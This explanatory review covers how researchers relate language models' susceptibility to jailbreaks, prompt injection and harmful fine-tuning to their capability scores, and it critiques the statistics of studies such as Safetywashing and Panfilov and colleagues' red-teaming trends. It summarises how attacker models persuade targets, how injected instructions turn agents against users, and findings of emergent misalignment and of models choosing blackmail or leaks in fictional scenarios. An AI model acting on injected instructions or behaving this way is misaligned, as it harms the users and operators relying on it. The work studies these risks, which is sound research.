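# Regressing attack susceptibility on capability scores across many AI models

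## What do these studies regress on what?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and attackers look for ways around that training. Some models are much harder to jailbreak or corrupt than others, which could be because of their ability, their safety training, or something else in how their developers built them. To find out why, some researchers attack many publicly available models in the same way and compare how easily each one fails with how well it scores on tests of general ability.

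*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models from one developer. On the two families of attack that all three faced, attackers succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5.1 may have been easier to attack because of its abilities, or because Anthropic changed its safety training. Three models are too few to tell which, so researchers pool results from more models, hoping that thirty or forty will be enough.

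### Where ability and refusals come from

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, *pretraining*, as feeding the model billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then refines the base model, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. *Alignment training* is the part of post-training that aims at acceptable behaviour, including refusals. A model that has learned in post-training to follow instructions is *instruction-tuned*, and developers usually release it under a label such as "instruct" or "chat".

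Post-training can make a model both more capable and more inclined to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from this stage.

Researchers measure ability with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, contains exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. A *capability score* summarizes a model's benchmark results in one number. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) uses the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) puts MMLU and GPQA scores on a common scale and averages them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the first principal component of scores on twelve benchmarks, which is the weighted combination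 along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

Summarizing a model's ability with one number is defensible, since Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks. Doing the same for safety would be much less defensible. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those sharing a capability label rank models consistently, but those sharing a safety label do not. Each attack therefore needs its own analysis.

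### Three attacks and what they yield

A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues tested 29 target models with four automated jailbreak methods, in which a second language model writes the prompts.

*Prompt injection* is an attack on agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a mailbox. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, to turn the agent against its user or operator. Two of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran test whether an agent follows such instructions.

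In a *fine-tuning attack*, someone trains a finished model further on data that makes it harmful. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 13 models on code with security holes, then had them complete harmless-looking sentences about unrelated topics, and some of the completions were violent. This spread from a narrow task to broad harmful behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

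For jailbreaks and prompt injection, the usual outcome is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that succeed. A *judge*, human or automated, decides what counts as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ASR is best understood as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, the permitted attacks, the criterion of success and how researchers combine repeated tries. For example, if an attack works 5% of the time on each independent try, counting any success in 25 tries gives an ASR of 72%. Panfilov and colleagues count the best of up to 25 attempts, whereas the Anthropic red-team study divides successes by all attempts. Their percentages should therefore not be compared directly, though models within each study are comparable if they faced the same procedure.

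Fine-tuning studies often don't use ASR. Schreiber and Goldstein scored completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Their outcome was the difference in scores between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. We use *susceptibility* to cover all these outcomes, meaning how easily a given attack makes a model behave harmfully.

### Why pool public models?

These studies pool existing models mainly because training new ones would cost too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no academic group is going to train thirty of them with deliberately varied ability and safety training. Attacking existing models is cheap. Panfilov and colleagues spent $2,000 on access to closed models, which outsiders can query but not download, and ran the rest on a single eight-processor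 machine. Pooling also lets studies include closed models, which outsiders could not rebuild at any price, and cover a wide range of sizes. The models in Schreiber and Goldstein range from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

These studies are *observational*, because researchers don't control how the models were trained. Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack studies with a medical trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. In attack studies, each developer chose its models' size, data and amount of safety work for its own reasons, and a rich developer can buy more of all three. Ability and alignment training may therefore rise together (collinearity). Outsiders also see only the models that developers chose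 to release.

Parts of these studies are experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein chose which copies of a model were given insecure code, so their evidence for the code's effect on that model is experimental, but the comparison between small and large models is not. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving every base model the same safety tuning, which would have moved their study closer to an experiment, but rejected the idea as too expensive and unlike real deployments.

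### The equation

Most of the analyses are versions, often stripped-down ones, of a single regression with one row of data per model:

logit(ASR) = b0 + b1·capability + b2·alignment indicator + family effect + error

The left side of the regression is the logit of the ASR. The logit of a share p is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6, while 10% becomes −2.2 and 1% becomes −4.6. A straight line fitted to raw percentages will eventually predict an ASR below zero for a very robust model. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and any value on a line fitted to them converts back to an ASR between 0 and 100%. In percentages, that line becomes an S-shaped curve, which is the shape Panfilov and colleagues saw in their data. The logit of exactly 0 or 100% is infinite, so they moved such values inward by half of one trial. With 50 trials, 0%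 becomes 1%.

The constant b0 sets the baseline. The main coefficient of interest is b1, the change in the log-odds of a successful attack per unit of capability, with the other terms held fixed. If b1 were −0.7 (a made-up value), each extra unit would roughly halve the odds, lowering an ASR of 50% to 33% and one of 10% to about 5%.

An *alignment indicator* is a measurable sign of how much alignment training a model received, such as its refusal rate on plain harmful requests or its "instruct" label. Its coefficient is b2. In practice, the indicator is the weakest part of the equation. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to use the computing power spent on safety tuning, but developers rarely disclose it. Many analyses leave the term out, and b1 then includes the effect of any alignment training that correlates with capability.

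The family effect gives each *model family*, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, its own baseline, so b1 is estimated from comparisons within families. Baselines like this can change a result substantially. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU accuracy and ASR across the 100 combinations. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03. Almost all of the apparent link therefore came from differences between models and between languages, and hardly any from a model doing better in a particular language than those averages would predict.

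The error term holds everything else, from judging mistakes to defences that nobody outside the company knows about.

Published studies use different regressions. Panfilov and colleagues fit a separate line for each target and use the capability gap between attacker and target as the predictor. Two studies of prompt injection fit a logistic regression to individual attempts, each recorded as a success or a failure, and model the logit of the success probability. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) includes terms for the model, the attack surface and the task, and *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) adjusts each model's success probability for the scenario and the evaluator. Both give every model its own term. This is a good way to learn which models are more susceptible to attack, but it cannot explain why, because these terms absorb all the differences between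 models and leave none for capability to explain.

### Reading the statistics: six invented models

Many papers report correlations instead of the full regression. The following models and numbers are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Refusal rate (%) | ASR (%) | Leftover capability | Leftover ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 60 | −10 | −5 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 46 | −15 | +1 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 | +10 | +5 |
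| D | 60 | 90 | 20 | −10 | −5 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 44 | +15 | −1 |
| F | 80 | 90 | 30 | +10 | +5 |

The *Pearson correlation* r measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. Its numerator is the sum, over the six models, of each model's difference from the average capability times its difference from the average ASR. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Here r is −1030/√(1750 × 1702), or −0.60, so more capable models look less susceptible.

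The *Spearman correlation*, the same calculation on ranks, is −0.66. It depends only on order, so order-preserving transformations such as the logit don't change it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice of using Pearson where the linear scale matters and Spearman to compare orderings.

*R²* is the share of the variation in one column that a fitted line accounts for. With a single predictor it is the square of r, here 0.36.

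The *p-value* is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the two quantities were unrelated. For six models and r = −0.60, it is 0.21, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from −0.95 to +0.42, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong negative relation to a moderate positive one.

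Real samples are often not much bigger. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of r = 0.67 between model size and emergent misalignment in 13 models (Spearman correlation 0.65, R² = 0.45, p = 0.012). The 95% confidence interval for r is about 0.19 to 0.89 (calculated here from their r and number of models). Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores in seven models, but +0.02 in eighteen. When they drew random seven-model subsets from the eighteen, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A result can also depend heavily on a single model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) recomputed its correlations with one model left out at a time, and in one of its three test environments the correlation between misalignment and model size fell as low as 0.12.

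Models A and C both refuse half of plain harmful requests, and C, the more capable of the two, has the higher ASR. The same pattern holds for D and F, while B and E are nearly level. The *partial correlation* measures this pattern. We use a straight line to predict capability from the refusal rate, subtract the prediction, and do the same for ASR. The last two columns show what is left over, and the correlation between them is +0.58. In a regression with capability as the only predictor, one more point of capability goes with 0.59 points less ASR, but with 0.20 points more once the refusal rate is added. Both figures use the plain percentage scale to keep the arithmetic simple.

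The invented data are consistent with two explanations. Capability may protect models from attack, or it may only seem to because the more capable models also refuse most. The second explanation is no better established than the first, since the interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.62 to +0.97. The adjustment also depends on how well the refusal rate serves as a proxy for alignment training, and it assumes linear relationships. Wang and colleagues hold capability fixed using a rank version, which first replaces the values in every column with their ranks and so handles curved relationships and outliers better.

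### Which way the sign points

If we replace the ASR with a "safety score", the share of attacks that fail, the same six models get different numbers: model A scores 40 instead of 60, and model D scores 80 instead of 20. The correlation with capability changes from −0.60 to +0.60 only because we changed the measure.

Both habits are common in the literature. From here on, a *susceptibility correlation* is positive when more capable models are more susceptible, whatever sign the original paper used. Wang and colleagues score every model so that higher is safer, so their correlation of +0.34 between capability and jailbreak safety across 41 models becomes −0.34. Ren and colleagues count failed attacks, so their correlations of −31.4%, −42.8% and −28.4% for three types of jailbreak become +0.31, +0.43 and +0.28. In their sample, then, the more capable chat models were somewhat easier to jailbreak.

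Panfilov and colleagues and *Safetywashing* both report negative correlations with capability, but their findings are opposite. Panfilov and colleagues found that ASR falls as the target's capability rises. *Safetywashing* measures the share of attacks that failed, according to a footnote on its scoring, so its negative correlation means that more capable models tended to resist a smaller share of attacks. Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as consistent with the one in *Safetywashing*.

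## Do safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability?

Attack studies need an outcome that isn't just another test of capability. If a "safety" score mostly reflects how much a model knows, it will correlate strongly with capability whether or not more capable models are safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues checked dozens of safety benchmarks for this problem and concluded that around half correlate highly with general capability.

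The title *Safetywashing* adapts *greenwashing*, a company's misleading advertising of its environmental virtue. Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the word in a forum post of the same name to describe misleadingly presenting one's projects as good for AI alignment. Ren and colleagues use it for presenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, a developer might train a larger model, find that it does better on a safety benchmark, and announce that its models have become safer.

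### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, two mathematics tests and several common-sense tests. The models were all open and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The researchers standardised each benchmark's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.

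The first principal component of this table gives each benchmark a weight, with the squares of the twelve weights adding up to one. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

capability score = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + w12·z12

where z1 to z12 are its standardised benchmark results. The average model scores zero. Mixtral 8x22B came top with 4.85, and the smallest Qwen1.5 model came last with −7.56.

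Finally, they oriented every safety metric so that a higher score meant a safer model, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score, which they call the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*. Most of these benchmarks involve no attack and so have no susceptibility correlation. For those, this section keeps the original sign, so a positive correlation means that more capable models score as safer.

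The component's 71% share of the variation mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate, so it adds little separate evidence for a single underlying ability. If all twelve correlated at 0.675, the average that Ren and colleagues found, the component would weight them equally and account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variation, or 70.2% (calculated here). This also explains why the choice of weights matters little. A reader commenting on their forum post about the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why they had not simply averaged the benchmarks. A co-author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models better, but suspected that plain averages would give very similar results.

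Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components at about the same time, but to predict how models would do on complex tasks, such as acting as agents, without training new models. Across 77 base models from 21 families, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores on eight benchmarks, and the first three for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

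Ruan and colleagues used more than one principal component in their predictions, whereas Ren and colleagues kept only the first. A benchmark that depends on a later component could therefore have a low capabilities correlation even though it measures an ability. MATH, a mathematics test, is a partial example. It is one of the twelve benchmarks that define the capability score, but its correlation with that score is only 0.62.

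### Which benchmarks follow capability?

The correlations for chat models cover almost the whole possible range.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
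| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes common in the US | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when the text leaves the matter open | −0.37 |
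| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless play in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

To judge how high these figures are, Ren and colleagues compare them with the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks, and with the correlation of 0.815 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They call anything below 0.40 low.

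The 0.675 yardstick is too low because it compares one benchmark with another, while the table compares each benchmark with a combination of twelve, in which much of the noise cancels out. A thirteenth capability benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve would correlate at about 0.81 with their combined score (calculated here). By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests, and MT-Bench and GPQA nearly do. The capability score misses a good deal of the variation in Chatbot Arena scores, which correlate with it at 0.62, though the same is true of MATH.

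Ren and colleagues suggest that the ethics results may depend on whether a benchmark tests knowledge or behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which is a kind of knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues later found that, among 21 models, those with more knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). Still, Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure had predicted their results poorly. For example, ANLI and jailbreak tests are both adversarial, but ANLI, a collection of reasoning questions selected because they fooled earlier models, has a capabilities correlation of 0.82, while more capable models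 were slightly easier to jailbreak.

WMDP scores depend heavily on capability. The benchmark tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so its scores have a strong negative correlation with capability. This makes it about as close to a pure capability test as QuALITY, but with the scoring reversed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models: GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. Regressing WMDP scores on capability would therefore mostly relate one measure of knowledge to another, although Ren and colleagues are right that nobody can use WMDP for safetywashing, since bigger models do worse on it.

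### Calibration: one property, two metrics

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcomes. *RMS calibration error* is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and success rate. Lower is better for both.

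Chat models with better Brier scores on MMLU were almost always more accurate on it, with a correlation of 0.955. For RMS calibration error, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. Both correlations use MMLU accuracy, not the twelve-benchmark capability score. The correlations for image classifiers were similar, at 0.985 and 0.15.

The reason is algebraic. Take all the questions that a model answers with confidence c, and let a be the share it gets right. The squared difference is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the average is

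a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score averages this sum over all levels of confidence. The term (a − c)² is the squared calibration error, and RMS calibration error is the square root of its average. The other term, a(1 − a), is called *refinement*. It falls from 0.25 when the model gets half the questions right to 0.09 when it gets 90% right, even if the model is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

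Two hypothetical models show the effect. The first gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second gets 90% right and always reports 100% confidence, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points, yet its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model ranks first by Brier score but second by RMS calibration error.

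The Brier score remains useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but it is misleading for comparing models that differ in accuracy. RMS calibration error is much better for that purpose, though its 0.20 correlation with accuracy is a favourable example. On two other question sets, PIQA and MedQA, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39. After Ren and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence to fit the data better, the three correlations were −0.08, −0.07 and 0.31.

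Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the metric in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with *balanced accuracy* (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records) but only 0.16 with *specificity* (the success rate on safe records alone). A worse flaw is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's official metric, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

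### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation with capability scores indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". This is a reasonable warning for anyone comparing models on that benchmark, but the benchmark may also measure something else.

Suppose a benchmark score equals 0.8 times a model's capability plus 0.6 times its honesty, with both standardised and uncorrelated. The score's correlation with capability is 0.8, about the same as for TruthfulQA, but a developer who raised honesty by one standard deviation without changing capability would still raise the score by 0.6 standard deviations. The correlation depends on how much the models differ in honesty as well as in capability. If every developer had done the same amount of honesty training, the correlation would have been 1, even though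 that training would still have raised every model's score.

TruthfulQA's 0.81 correlation with capability comes from its multiple-choice version. When Ren and colleagues had chat models write their own answers and a judge model score them for truth, the correlation fell to 0.33. It was 0.73 when answers also had to be informative, so that "I have no comment" no longer counted as a success. Much of the apparent link between truthfulness and capability may therefore be a link between capability and giving informative answers.

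Training can also create a correlation between safety scores and capability. One test measures how often a model responds safely to requests for help with cyberattacks. Its scores had a correlation with capability of −0.20 among base models and +0.40 among chat models. Chat models have been through post-training, so the positive correlation may be partly because developers gave their more capable models more effective safety training.

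A reader of the forum post raised a general version of this objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety research to them, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. The reader added that choosing more models with safety interventions could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation. A co-author agreed that the correlations are not evidence of an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks. The co-author defended them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow, and suggested computing them within one class of models, or even one family. This is a fair defence of the method as a screening tool, but it also amounts to a concession that the method cannot separate capability from alignment training.

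The claim that around half of safety benchmarks correlate with capability depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues include GPQA and QuALITY among the safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Those researchers want to know whether a method helps people get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. The model's own accuracy on the questions does not measure this, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. In the NeurIPS proceedings version of the paper, Ren and colleagues instead put GPQA among the capability benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues did the same with TruthfulQA.

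The correlations also depend on which models are included. Eight of the 26 chat models were Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. Even if we treat all 26 as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA and from −0.66 to +0.02 for ambiguous BBQ (calculated here). So the strong correlations are reliable for models of this kind, but the weak ones may have the wrong sign. The conference version, with 22 chat models and fourteen capability benchmarks, gives +0.29 for ambiguous BBQ instead of −0.37. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 in their first nine models to 0.16 in twenty.

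### What should benchmark designers do?

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities, which takes little effort and would have exposed most of the problems above. They also want developers to stop claiming safety progress based on benchmarks that track capability, and to recheck the correlations as training methods change. They argue that asking people to use a benchmark only as intended isn't enough. BBQ's creators presented its disambiguated questions as a check on the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric.

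Ren and colleagues also recommend designing benchmarks with low correlations to capability, but noise can also produce a low correlation. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, but a designer who selects for it will tend to favour noisy tests along with distinctive ones. A better target is a benchmark that correlates weakly with capability, gives consistent results when repeated, and produces different scores after known safety interventions.

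They also advise safety researchers to focus on problems that scale won't solve. They reason that if a property improves whenever models become more capable, capability researchers will improve it anyway. This argument works only if the benchmark measures the property. A model could learn to recognise the right answer on ETHICS without becoming more inclined to act on it. The forum post concedes this in a footnote and adds that a highly correlated benchmark may not show how the property could diverge from capability.

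### Does the finding hold for newer models?

A single general factor still accounts for most of the variation in capability benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) ran a factor analysis, a method similar to principal component analysis, on 156 models' scores across ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

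Safety benchmarks are less unified. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight of them on 134 chat models, including models from the Qwen3.6 series. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in scores, and three explained 77%. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness combined refusing harmful requests with *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlation with truthfulness was only 0.01. An average of the eight scores would therefore mix separate things, and a model could raise it by refusing indiscriminately. However, the analysis did not include capability benchmarks, so the truthfulness factor could still partly measure capability.

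*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tests the link between safety and capability benchmarks using 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others under their own label, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Individual answers showed a similar pattern for ethics. For pairs of benchmarks, the researchers compared a statistical model that assumed one underlying ability with one that assumed a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored how well each model predicted held-out answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark, assuming separate abilities raised the score by 0.012 on average, the same as for two capability benchmarks.

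Refusal was an exception. Pairing a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark gave an improvement of 0.062, the largest of any label combination, because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

The study's findings on bias differ from those of Ren and colleagues, who found it to be mostly independent of capability. The choice of metric explains part of the difference. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference of 0.15 in average correlation (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In recent model releases, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report, so safetywashing remains possible.

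Test format may also produce some of the correlations. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. ETHICS and multiple-choice TruthfulQA may correlate with capability partly because so many capability benchmarks are also multiple-choice. TruthfulQA's correlation drops when models write their answers, which fits this explanation. MT-Bench doesn't fit it, because its correlation is still 0.79 even though a judge model scores free conversation.

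When Ren and colleagues analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released after it, their main findings held in both groups. So among newer models too, many benchmarks presented as safety tests largely measure capability, and some do not. The individual coefficients from 2024 are less likely to hold. Several of the twelve capability benchmarks can no longer distinguish between strong models, since OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 100% on one and about 96% on another in the researchers' tests. The researchers also expected some correlations to change. TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to scale in weaker models, and they predicted that resistance to sycophancy would likewise start to rise with capability.

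The result on refusal is the most useful for attack studies. Jailbreaks aim to defeat refusals, and refusal benchmarks are among the safety tests that a general capability score predicts least well. Attack success rate is therefore unlikely to be just another measure of capability, and its correlation with capability, whether positive or negative, needs a separate explanation.

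## How does jailbreak success change with the capability of attacker and target?

Jailbreak success may depend on the attacker's capability as well as the target's. Panfilov and colleagues measured both in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, first posted in May 2025. They wanted to know whether red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does, would still work once targets became more capable than their attackers. In February 2026 they revised the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, adding more pairs of models and changing "laws" to "trends" in the title.

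The study tested 22 attacker models against 29 targets, covering more than 600 of the 638 possible pairs. Each attacker tried to get its target to fulfil 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, by persuading it in ordinary language, much as a human red-teamer would. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each request. MMLU-Pro scores measured the capability of both attackers and targets.

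With 50 requests per attacker-target pair, the result for any single pair is imprecise. An observed attack success rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21% (calculated here). The trends are more reliable because they combine many pairs. But the sample for testing whether capable targets are harder to jailbreak is 29 models, no matter how many attackers each one faced.

### Better attackers, tougher targets

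An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Scores on the social-science parts of the test were especially good predictors, which makes sense if these attacks depend on persuasion. The link between attacker capability and ASR is the study's strongest result, because every target faced many attackers. A target's safety training is the same whichever model attacks it, so it can't explain why some attackers do better than others.

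It also means a released model's ASR can rise even if the model doesn't change. Panfilov and colleagues point out that better open models give attackers better tools against systems already in use.

The trend was reversed for targets, with more capable targets having a lower ASR (R² = 0.83). For a straight-line fit, this R² corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91 between capability and susceptibility (calculated here), whereas Ren and colleagues found weakly positive correlations. However, the fit excludes four early Llama models, which were far harder to jailbreak than expected from their capability scores.

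### The capability gap

To combine the two trends, the researchers defined the *capability gap* as the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. A positive gap means the attacker is more capable. Logits give more weight to differences near the top of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the number of wrong answers, adds 0.75.

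They then fitted a separate line for each target:

logit(ASR) = k·gap + b

The slope k is the change in the log-odds of success when the gap grows by one unit, and b is the log-odds when attacker and target are equally capable. For a target that scores 0.60, with k = 1.73 (the median slope in the study) and b set to 0 for illustration, an attacker that scores 0.40 has a gap of −0.81 and a predicted ASR of 20%. The predicted ASR is 50% for an equally capable attacker and 85% for one that scores 0.80.

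These regressions tell us less about targets than they seem to. Within one regression the target's score never changes, so the equation can be rewritten as

logit(ASR) = k·logit(attacker score) + [b − k·logit(target score)]

The part in brackets is a constant, so the slope measures only the effect of the attacker's capability, and subtracting the target's score only changes b. The same line would fit equally well if the target's capability had no effect.

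The value of b also reflects anything else that makes a target robust. Suppose two targets both have a capability score of 0.60, but one has a b of +1 and the other, after much more safety training, has a b of −2 (invented numbers). An equally capable attacker would succeed on 73% of requests against the first target and 12% against the second, although the capability gap is zero in both cases.

Using one curve for all targets assumes that an increase in target capability lowers the ASR by exactly as much as an equal increase in attacker capability raises it. We can't test this with one target's regression alone, but we can by comparing the intercepts, b, across targets. If only the capability gap mattered, b would be about the same for every target. If target capability had no effect, b would rise with the target's score to offset the formula's subtraction of that score.

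### Forecasting the human attacker

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to predict how well human red-teamers would do against future models. They treated a human as an attacker with a score of 0.898 and reported median parameters of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

Against a target that scores 0.90, the gap is 2.175 − 2.197, or −0.022. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives log-odds of −0.83, which convert to an ASR of 30%. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap is −0.769, the log-odds are −2.12, and the ASR is 11%.

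This calculation uses the equation as the paper's appendix writes it, but it conflicts with other parts of the paper. Most of the intercepts listed for individual targets are positive, so their median can't be −0.79. The text also calls an equally capable attacker "highly effective", whereas an intercept of −0.79 would give such an attacker an ASR of only 31%. The minus sign may be a mistake. Or −0.79 may be the gap at which half of the requests succeed, in which case the log-odds are 1.73 × (gap + 0.79). The choice makes a large difference to the forecast (all figures calculated here):

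| Meaning of −0.79 | Equally capable target | Target scoring 0.90 | Target scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept, as written | 31% | 30% | 11% |
| Intercept with the wrong sign | 69% | 68% | 37% |
| Gap at which half of requests succeed | 80% | 79% | 51% |

Either of the last two fits the rest of the paper better than the first. In all three, raising the target's score from 0.90 to 0.95 divides the predicted odds of success by 3.6. But human red-teamers may start from a success rate much higher than 30%, and could still succeed on about half of requests against a target that scores 0.95.

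The human score is a weak point because MMLU-Pro is an exam, and a person who would do badly on it might be very good at jailbreaking. The forecast also holds the human's ability constant while the targets improve, though red-teamers learn from each other and can use AI models.

### The four missing Llamas

The researchers excluded the early Llama models after seeing that they didn't fit. They disclosed this, and a trend line for typical models is a reasonable thing to want. But a few outliers can matter a great deal in a sample this small. Suppose 25 targets have a correlation of −0.91, and we add four that are one standard deviation below average in both capability and ASR. R² drops from 0.83 to 0.46. If the four are two standard deviations below average in ASR, it drops to 0.23. (The positions of the four models are invented.)

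The four excluded models also matter because they had heavy safety training without being especially capable. When capability and safety training tend to rise together, models with much of one and little of the other are the best evidence for separating their effects. These four were robust, which suggests that safety training can protect a model that isn't highly capable. Leaving them out makes capability look like a better predictor than it is.

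The four models don't rule out an effect of capability. Safety training could explain why they are so robust, and capability could still explain much of the difference among the other 25. To check, we would need to know how much safety training each of those 25 received, which developers rarely disclose.

### Other explanations for the target trend

Panfilov and colleagues urge caution in comparing targets from different families. Developers differ in their training data, their safety methods and the requests they want refused, so a line fitted across all the families partly reflects those differences.

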